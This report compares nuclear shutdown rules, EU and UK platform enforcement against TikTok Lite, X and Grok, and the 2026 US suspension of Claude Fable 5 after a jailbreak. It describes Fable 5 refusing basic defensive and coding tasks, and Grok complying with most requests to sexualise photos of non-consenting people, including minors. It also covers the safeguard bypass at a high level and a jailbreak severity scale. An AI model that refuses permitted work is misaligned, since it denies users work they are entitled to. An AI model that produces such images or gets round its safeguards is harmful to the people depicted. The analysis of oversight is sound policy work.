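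The NRC cautions against relying too heavily on procedures and training, especially if the justification depends on optimistic assumptions about how reliable they will be. The FAA made similarly optimistic assumptions to justify relying on 737 MAX pilots.

The biggest danger is that a second system fails during the first one's completion time. The example plant may run for nine days with one of its two pumps out. If both were out, the core-damage frequency might be 1 in 1,000 per year, which would allow only nine hours. Adding the risks of the two outages would miss this, because each pump's importance depends on whether the other works.

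Plants need to identify dangerous combinations of out-of-service equipment beforehand and restrict them. Before planned work, they must also assess the risk, given everything else that is out of service, and reassess it if something else breaks. The completion time when several redundant systems are out of service shouldn't be longer than when only one is.

Technical specifications can also allow for equipment that is only partly impaired. Under model wording in a 1980 letter from the NRC, a pump that has lost only its emergency power can still count as operable if its normal power works and its redundant counterparts are in order. If the counterparts have problems of their own, the pump may no longer count as operable, and the same loss of emergency power can start a shutdown.

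### Why shutdown is the default

When a completion time expires, the plant has to shut down without waiting for an order. The NRC doesn't have to prove that the plant has become dangerous, and the owner can't gain time by disputing the evidence. Unlike Boeing when its repair date slipped, a nuclear plant's owner has to ask for more time if it expects to miss the deadline, and the plant stops producing electricity if the NRC refuses. This gives the owner a strong reason to keep spare parts and start the repair at once.

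But shutting down has its own risks. It can interrupt the feedwater, and the plant then needs its backup cooling systems, one of which may be the system that is broken. If the plant keeps running, it needs the backup only if something else interrupts the feedwater before the repair is finished. *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown*, the NRC analysis that used the 39 losses of feedwater, compared the risks of the two options. Which was riskier depended on how likely a shutdown was to cause a loss of feedwater.

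The same data include 39 losses of feedwater in 66 plant-years, so the chance of one in any seven days of operation is about 1.1%. If a shutdown is more likely than that to cause the same loss, it is safer to keep the plant running during a repair that takes a week or less. If a shutdown has a 5% chance of causing the loss, running is safer for any repair that takes less than about a month. This rough comparison leaves out every other kind of accident, but it shows why an immediate shutdown isn't always the cautious choice.

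The usual formula for added risk leaves out the danger of shutting down. A plant whose request is close to the limit can also compare the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run. But the NRC doesn't consider the danger of shutting down a sufficient reason to keep running with a serious fault. If both risks are large, the plant should first look for ways to reduce them.

### When the NRC extends a completion time

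The NRC can let a plant run past its completion time by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion, which is a decision not to enforce a license requirement for a brief period. The license itself does not change. The NRC reasons that a reactor is safest when it is either running at power or fully shut down, and that moving between the two can add risk. A forced shutdown may also be harmful if the electricity grid is unstable.

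A plant can get a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED) only for an unexpected, temporary problem that it could not reasonably have avoided. It must first consider a license amendment, including an emergency one, and it can't use a NOED to finish routine maintenance. If the owner knew that the equipment was deteriorating, the NRC looks at what the owner had done about it. The agency says "it is not appropriate to just plan on requesting a NOED once something breaks".

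The plant has to justify the extra time and describe its compensating measures, according to the NRC's *Final NOED Supporting Statement*. The plant calculates the added risk with nearly the same formula, but the model treats only the equipment expected to be out during the extension as out of service, instead of assuming the usual average for maintenance. The extra time has to cover testing as well as repair, whereas Tesla's recall counted a car as repaired once it had the new software.

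The plant must also show that the extension causes "no net increase in risk". The NRC defines this as no significant increase after compensating measures, with the risk staying within the level the agency accepts during routine maintenance. That standard is reasonable, but the phrase makes it sound stricter than it is, and the agency should probably say "small increase" instead.

In May 1994 the NRC discovered that its staff had not always applied the policy consistently, and it set up a team to review its rules and practices, according to the agency's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion*. Its inspector general carried out a separate assessment.

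The policy also has weaknesses that more consistent decisions wouldn't fix. The NRC has to decide quickly, and much of the analysis comes from the company making the request, which will lose money if the NRC refuses. NRC risk analysts join the discussions but have little time to find mistakes. The public usually gets 30 days to comment on a license amendment, but the NRC has to decide on a notice of enforcement discretion sooner than that. If owners come to expect extensions, they also have less reason to prepare for the original deadline.

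These are good reasons to keep notices rare and to publish the justification for each one, but not strong reasons to abolish them. Without notices, a rigid deadline would sometimes force a plant into a shutdown that is more dangerous than another day of operation.

Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the NRC recently revised its enforcement policy to extend notices to nonpower facilities, which include research reactors.

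The agency also proposed two broad overhauls of its reactor rules in 2026. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarizes 17 key provisions of the July proposal, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the main changes in the September one. Neither list includes completion times or the duty to shut down. But the July proposal would let plants use calculated risk to show that a change to the facility does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the chance of an accident or malfunction. An error in the risk model could do more harm when it affects a facility change than when it affects a completion time, because the change can last for decades, while a completion time normally ends within two weeks.

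## TikTok Lite, X and Grok under European and British platform law

A nuclear plant has to shut down when its repair time runs out, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. Under European platform law, by contrast, a social network normally stays online while the regulator investigates it, finds that it broke the law and waits for it to fix the problem. A regulator that wants to stop the service sooner has to justify doing so.

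The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these firms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and reduce them. The European Commission enforces these duties itself. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces a separate law, the Online Safety Act.

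Both laws target platforms but increasingly apply to AI products too. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its list of DSA cases.

### The steps of the Digital Services Act

| Step | What happens | Does the service keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings | The Commission investigates a suspected breach | Yes |
| Interim measures | The Commission orders temporary limits because waiting could seriously harm users | Only within those limits |
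| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the firm what it seems to have done wrong, and the firm can reply | Yes |
| Binding commitments | The firm offers changes, and the Commission makes them compulsory | Yes, with the changes |
| Non-compliance decision | The Commission finds a breach, orders the firm to end it and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover | Yes |
| Action plan | The firm proposes repairs, and the Commission sets a time for them | Yes |
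| Periodic penalties | The firm pays up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply | Yes |
| Court-ordered block | A court temporarily cuts off access | No |

A case need not go through every step, because the Commission can accept commitments or impose interim measures at any point after it opens proceedings. Interim measures require only a case that looks convincing at first sight, so the Commission can act before it has proved a breach, as the Italian regulator did with ChatGPT.

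A court order blocking a service is much harder to get, because the Commission must first have used up its other powers. The breach must also still be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The regulator in the firm's home country, which is Ireland for both TikTok and X, then asks a court to restrict access for four weeks at a time.

Between those two extremes, the service keeps running while the case lasts, which can be years. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing proceedings, according to BABL AI's *EU Announces Formal Proceedings Against Social Media Giant, X, for Potential Violations*. National regulators can't step in if the Commission is slow, because they lose their DSA powers over a suspected breach once the Commission opens a case, as IT-Online explains.

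The Commission's list, updated on November 6, 2026, includes one threat to impose interim measures. It does not yet show any of the toughest steps, which are an order imposing those measures, periodic penalties and a block.

### TikTok Lite: two days

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a new version of its app, in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, according to EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. The European Commission suspected that the scheme could be addictive.

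The DSA requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a major new feature before launch. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* reports that TikTok launched the rewards programme without doing so. The Commission asked for an assessment on April 17 and extended its deadlines, but TikTok missed those too. On April 22 the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the programme. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said the suspension would go ahead unless TikTok gave "compelling proof of its safety", the Observatory reports.

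TikTok suspended the scheme on April 24. In August it promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) announced that these promises were binding. A breach could lead to a fine, and the case closed 105 days after it opened, according to Tech Monitor.

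The Commission asked TikTok for evidence that the TikTok Lite rewards scheme was safe and treated the lack of any as a reason to stop it, without having to show that the scheme was addictive. This approach is normal in nuclear regulation but unusual for consumer software. Compliance was also very simple to verify, because anyone could open the app and see whether the rewards were gone.

One objection is that a regulator could end a harmless feature by threatening to suspend it. TikTok gave up the rewards scheme under threat, so no court tested the Commission's suspicion. But TikTok could have answered the threat with a risk assessment, which it already had a duty to write. The suspension would also have covered only the rewards, so users could still have watched videos.

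The timing also helped. The scheme was only weeks old and available in two countries, so TikTok had little to lose by dropping it. A year later, TikTok might have had millions of users who expected their points, and so a much stronger reason to fight.

### X: deadlines for a plan

The Commission took far longer over X, the social network formerly called Twitter. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and sent preliminary findings in July 2024. On December 5, 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for three breaches:

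- X sold the blue checkmark, which had once shown that Twitter had verified an account, without properly checking who was behind the account
- its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough
- it gave researchers too little access to public data

X had 60 working days to explain how it would end its deceptive use of checkmarks and 90 to submit an action plan for the other two breaches, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The periods differ because the deceptive checkmarks broke a rule that covers online platforms generally, while the other two breaches concern duties that only the largest services have. Breaches of those duties require an action plan under the DSA, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion on the plan.

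X had about three months to say what it intended to do about a badge, but neither period was a deadline for the repair itself.

X met that deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that on March 12, 2026 a Commission spokesman said X had submitted remedies, but he gave no details. The media lawyer Matthias Kettemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*, called it "a good day for Europeans and their rights". He understood that EU users would no longer be able to simply buy the badge.

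More than four months later, on July 29, *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, reported that anyone could still get the checkmark by paying for X Premium, and that it looked the same as the old one. The paper warned that scammers exploit the confusion, and also called on X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with the badge. The Commission's list shows no decision on X's proposal by early November. Changing the algorithm might take a while, but X could surely have given the paid badge a different color in the meantime.

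X also paid the fine or provided a guarantee for it by mid-March. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reports that it paid, while Sumsub's *EU Confirms Elon Musk’s X Cooperated in €120m Fine* (2026) says only that it did one or the other.

X's action plan was due on April 28, but the Commission did not announce when X submitted it. The national regulators' board has a month to comment and gave its opinion on June 15, so either the plan or the opinion seems to have been late. The board considered the proposed changes partly adequate, the audit measures inadequate, and the plan as a whole insufficient.

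The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July, after clarifying several points X must take into account. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make its advertising archive easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop banning them by contract from collecting it automatically. An outside auditor will then check the changes, and X must follow any recommendations in full, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the audit is due within six months of the plan's implementation, so the Commission may not know whether the changes worked until July 2027, three years after its preliminary findings.

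An outside audit is better than the self-certification that TicketNetwork abused in Connecticut. But the board's main complaint was about the audit, and the Commission let the six months start although the board had not approved a method for verifying the result.

Much of the delay comes from the procedure. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 and accepted its action plan five months later. It gave X 90 working days to write its plan, and the DSA allows about two more months to review a plan before the implementation period begins.

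A firm that cooperates can finish sooner. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok about its own advertising archive, with deadlines of up to 12 months, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok paid no fine and had up to 19 months from the Commission's preliminary findings to complete the changes, compared with about 30 months for X, which was fined after holding out.

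X, its owner Elon Musk and the parent company xAI Holdings filed separate appeals against the decision with the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. xAI Holdings argues, among other things, that the Commission ignored how new the alleged breach was and fined it for a period before the company existed, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026) records. The US government has said it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically pause a decision, and X continued to submit its plans. TikTok, by contrast, won a stay from an Irish court and left its data transfers unchanged.

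### Grok: restrictions in stages

Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, is built into X. In late 2025 users found that they could ask it to undress people in ordinary photos, and the results appeared publicly on X. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those appeared to show women, Computer Weekly reports.

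Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the estimate from a sample covering 11 days.

X first put the responsibility on users. In early January it warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On January 7, Jaruszewski reported that Grok was still sexualizing pictures of famous women and minors (*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, 2026).

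On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. This meant fewer people could make sexual deepfakes, and those who could were easier to identify, but Grok would still do what they asked. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the Philippines followed a few days later. In mid-January, X said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). All three countries had restored access by early February, after X gave them assurances about its safeguards.

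A limit based on the user's location does not fully protect people where the law applies, because someone in a country without such a law can still upload a photo of a woman in London. Italy's ban on ChatGPT had the same weakness.

Reuters tested the restrictions independently. Nine of its reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round at the end of the month. The drop may reflect a partial repair, but with so few requests it could also be chance. X had fixed the most visible part of the problem, since Grok's public account was producing fewer such images, but the chatbot itself still did what the restrictions seemed to rule out.

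Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, X had few people who could find or repair a fault like this, whatever deadline a regulator set.

### The British investigation

Ofcom wrote to X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X answered on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12.

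Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom first gathers evidence. Ofcom explains that if it finds a failure, it issues a provisional decision, and the company can respond in full before the final one. Ofcom can then order specific changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The service keeps running throughout.

In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers block it. Courts can also make interim orders before Ofcom has reached a decision, if a failure is likely and the risk of harm is too high to wait. Ofcom and the Commission could both have sought a quick stop, but Ofcom has to persuade a judge, while the Commission can impose interim measures itself. Britain did not block Grok, though Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries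 censorship* suggested in January that it could be the next country to do so.

In February, Ofcom confirmed that it had not issued X a provisional or final notice of a breach over such images. The investigation was still running in October, nine months after it opened, when Ofcom published its latest update.

The same update also covered illegal hate and terrorist content on X, on which the company now sends Ofcom quarterly reports. The first report showed that X was reviewing users' complaints faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. A firm can review complaints faster without removing much more illegal content, so a regulator setting a target for repair has to choose carefully what to measure.

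Ofcom is also tightening the rules for the whole industry. On September 9 it warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). This grace period is separate from the investigation, which concerns what X has already done.

### The European investigation

On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

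X's own reports suggest that it did not assess Grok's risks. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If she is right, X made the same mistake as TikTok with its reward scheme, but with a far more harmful feature.

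Yet the Commission's list shows no threat of interim measures this time. As of early November it showed no preliminary findings about Grok either, and on December 3 Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided. One explanation is that X had announced its restrictions before the case opened, which made it harder to argue urgency. Vergnolle also describes heavy US government pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less.

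The first explanation would be better if the restrictions had clearly worked. The Commission could have proposed suspending, in the EU, only Grok's editing of photos of real people until an outside tester had confirmed that the safeguards worked. X would have lost one feature while the rest of the network and the chatbot kept running. Such a suspension seems easier to justify than the one the Commission threatened over TikTok Lite, where the harm was only suspected.

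The EU added a ban on AI "nudification" tools to its AI Act and began to apply it in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will achieve much unless regulators vigorously enforce the existing ones.

### Threats and deadlines compared

| Case | What the authorities did | When the conduct changed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards | Within two days |
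| X's checkmark | The Commission ordered a change and allowed 60 working days for a proposal | Not after almost eight months |
| X's advertising archive and data access | The Commission ordered a change and allowed 90 working days for a plan | Due after about 13 months |
| Grok's images | Ofcom demanded an explanation within four days, and three countries blocked the service | Partly, within about ten days |

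Conduct changed much faster under the threat of a stop, but other differences between the cases make the comparison in the table less clear. TikTok could end its scheme by switching it off and gave up very little by doing so, while X earns money from selling its checkmark. X was also under pressure over Grok from the press and the public as well as from regulators, so nobody can say how much the blocks contributed. The table covers only changes in conduct. Nobody measured how much less time people spent on TikTok Lite or how many scams the blue badge made possible.

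Even so, a long window could have allowed serious harm in the Grok case. The 23,000 images were produced over 11 days, or about 2,000 a day. At that rate, if X had left the image tool unchanged for the 60 working days it got to propose a new checkmark, the tool would have produced more than 170,000 further images of child abuse. A paid badge that misleads people for another three months is a nuisance and sometimes costs them money, but it does far less harm.

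The Commission could legally treat the two faults differently, since interim measures depend on urgency and on the harm that delay could cause. But it lacked a weekly figure showing whether X's restrictions were working. AI Forensics had counted images from public posts within days of the outbreak, and a regulator could have required X to supply the same count, along with the chatbot figures that outsiders cannot see. If the numbers had risen or failed to fall, the regulator would have had a reason to suspend the feature before the investigation ended.

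## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

X's chatbot Grok stayed online in Britain and the EU while regulators investigated it. The US government acted much faster in June 2026, when it learned that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Users lost access to the model the next evening, before anyone had established how serious the fault was, and did not regain it for more than two weeks.

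| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The White House issues an executive order on advanced AI |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials about the bypass |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department clears Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations |
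| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

### A tense release

Fable 5 was the public version of a type of model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly. The company released the first Mythos model in April to 12 American firms so that they could patch flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The list of users then grew. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved 111 organizations, many of them abroad, but that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

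The executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary way for developers and the government to cooperate on frontier model releases, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order also directed federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives August as the deadline, so Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months before then. Even so, officials had told the company that this release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

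A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody objected. But Lawfare reports that an administration official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to delay and the company declined. A formal review would have left a record of any notices and any requests to delay.

### What the government asked for

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the bypass promptly. The government learned of it partly by chance, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

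The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details and only requested that Fable 5 be taken down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. An official described hours of talks starting early on Friday, while Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m.

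A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If so, Anthropic could have had time to make repairs, but probably only with the model offline. Ninety minutes is far too short to train and test a new safety classifier, so in practice the demand was to withdraw the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether in the United States or abroad, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

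### Why export law had no remediation window

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. The Commerce Department had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

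The order had no remediation window because a license requirement forbids future transfers whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. The letter applied "until further notice", and Lutnick gave no reasons for it (News Times, 2026), so Anthropic had no deadline to meet and no stated problem to fix. It could apply for a license or try to persuade the department to change its decision.

The order could also have slowed the repair. The rule on "deemed exports" treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department exempted those employees on June 26, but only for Mythos 5.

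Lutnick cited two provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says that using it to restrict every foreign person worldwide is unprecedented.

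It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

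The department could reply that access can leak the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's answers. An answer itself might also count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

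An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

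### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government feared that if researchers at an American company could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days, foreign hackers could too. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because none was as capable as Mythos.

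Anthropic replied that the bypass did not give access to those abilities. It said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so requiring developers to withdraw a model for each one would stop almost all releases.

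Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who had advised on an international agreement about export controls. She concluded that the researchers had obtained only the kind of help that defenders need every day, and called the order "heavy-handed and hasty" in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She is credible, but she got the report from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

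Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If Moussouris was right that no other outsider had seen the report, their letter is better evidence about what AI models can do in general than about this bypass.

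On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the Amazon report. Its claim is specific, and anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it. The government published nothing comparable. But Anthropic's comparison with those models covers only what Amazon found, and officials implied that the other five companies got further.

The government could also argue that it had to act before it knew how far the bypass reached. That would be a good reason for a short suspension, but a weaker one for a suspension of more than two weeks, because officials could quickly have tested whether other models gave the same answers. On the evening of the order, Anthropic named GPT-5.5 as one that did.

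The government's other dispute with Anthropic makes its motives for the export controls harder to judge. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favors closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons.

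Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected in June to the lack of evidence and of a fair process, not to the government's having the power to stop a release.

### Negotiating the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials over the following days. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had stalled by Tuesday, and cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. If officials had kept that condition, the suspension might never have ended. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule based on perfect technical control may be incompatible with having useful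 frontier models.

Sources told Axios that personality differences and the speed of the technology had led the government to use "a blunt instrument" too hastily (*They screwed us*, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place for some users of Mythos 5. He cleared a list of organizations and their foreign employees to use it, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This made sense because only government-approved organizations could use it.

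The letter of June 30 lifted the controls on both models after a new assessment of the risk that they would reach hostile users. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the commitments that Lutnick cited. Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and report them
- work with the government on how it releases current and future models
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

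The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

The FAA's conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service named the parts and software that airlines had to install. By contrast, Lutnick's terms, as Baran reports them, mostly concern future cooperation and set no level of jailbreak resistance that Fable 5 must maintain. Anthropic doesn't know how bad the next bypass would have to be to trigger another suspension, and the public has no standard for judging whether the government is applying its terms fairly.

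Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to let them test any new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak. It will also contribute staff and computing power to joint research.

Another developer, almost certainly OpenAI, accepted a limit before release. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it was offering its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but Axios reported at the time that OpenAI's model had gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. The main model was probably GPT-5.6 Sol, since GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's flagship in mid-June. The developer called the limit a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. The restriction was much milder than the one on Fable 5 because no customers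 depended on the model yet.

### The new classifier and its false refusals

Anthropic's new safety classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, checked the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside check is an improvement on Tesla's recall, in which the company released its own remedy and the regulator questioned it afterwards. But Anthropic reported the verdict in one sentence, without scores. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the original order is harder to justify.

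Even before the repair, Anthropic blocked some requests that were probably innocent, as a "safety margin" against dangerous ones that look similar. It had set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and on launch day security workers joked about how often the model refused basic defensive tasks. The repair made refusals more common in ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

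Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a tiny increase in the share wrongly blocked can affect a lot of people. Suppose users send 10 million harmless coding requests a day, and the new classifier raises the share it wrongly blocks from 2% to 2.5%. That is 50,000 more blocked requests a day. If 100 people a day try the reported technique and the classifier stops 99 of them, it wrongly blocks about 500 more requests for each attack it stops. These numbers are invented, but a real calculation would need the same inputs. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each stopped attack would have done.

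If Anthropic was right about the bypass, blocking these requests improved safety very little. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. But Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic may have made its product worse for programmers to stop something that its other models could already do. If the government was right that the technique could unlock more dangerous abilities, blocking the requests looks much more worthwhile.

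Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that Anthropic could at least block the reported technique, but the extra refusals support her prediction about defenders. The day after Fable 5 returned, she argued in a post that the country was still slowing its defenders down.

A pass mark that counts only successful attacks would push developers towards this kind of repair, because a classifier that blocks more of everything will always score better. A fairer test would limit both the number of successful attacks and the number of harmless requests blocked.

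### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Soon after the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it was developing with other companies and asked outsiders for criticism. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines the level.

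| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
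| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The scale adds the scores, so a well-known, easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could otherwise get a high total.

Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible safeguard because a developer that is losing money during a suspension has a reason to argue for a lower level.

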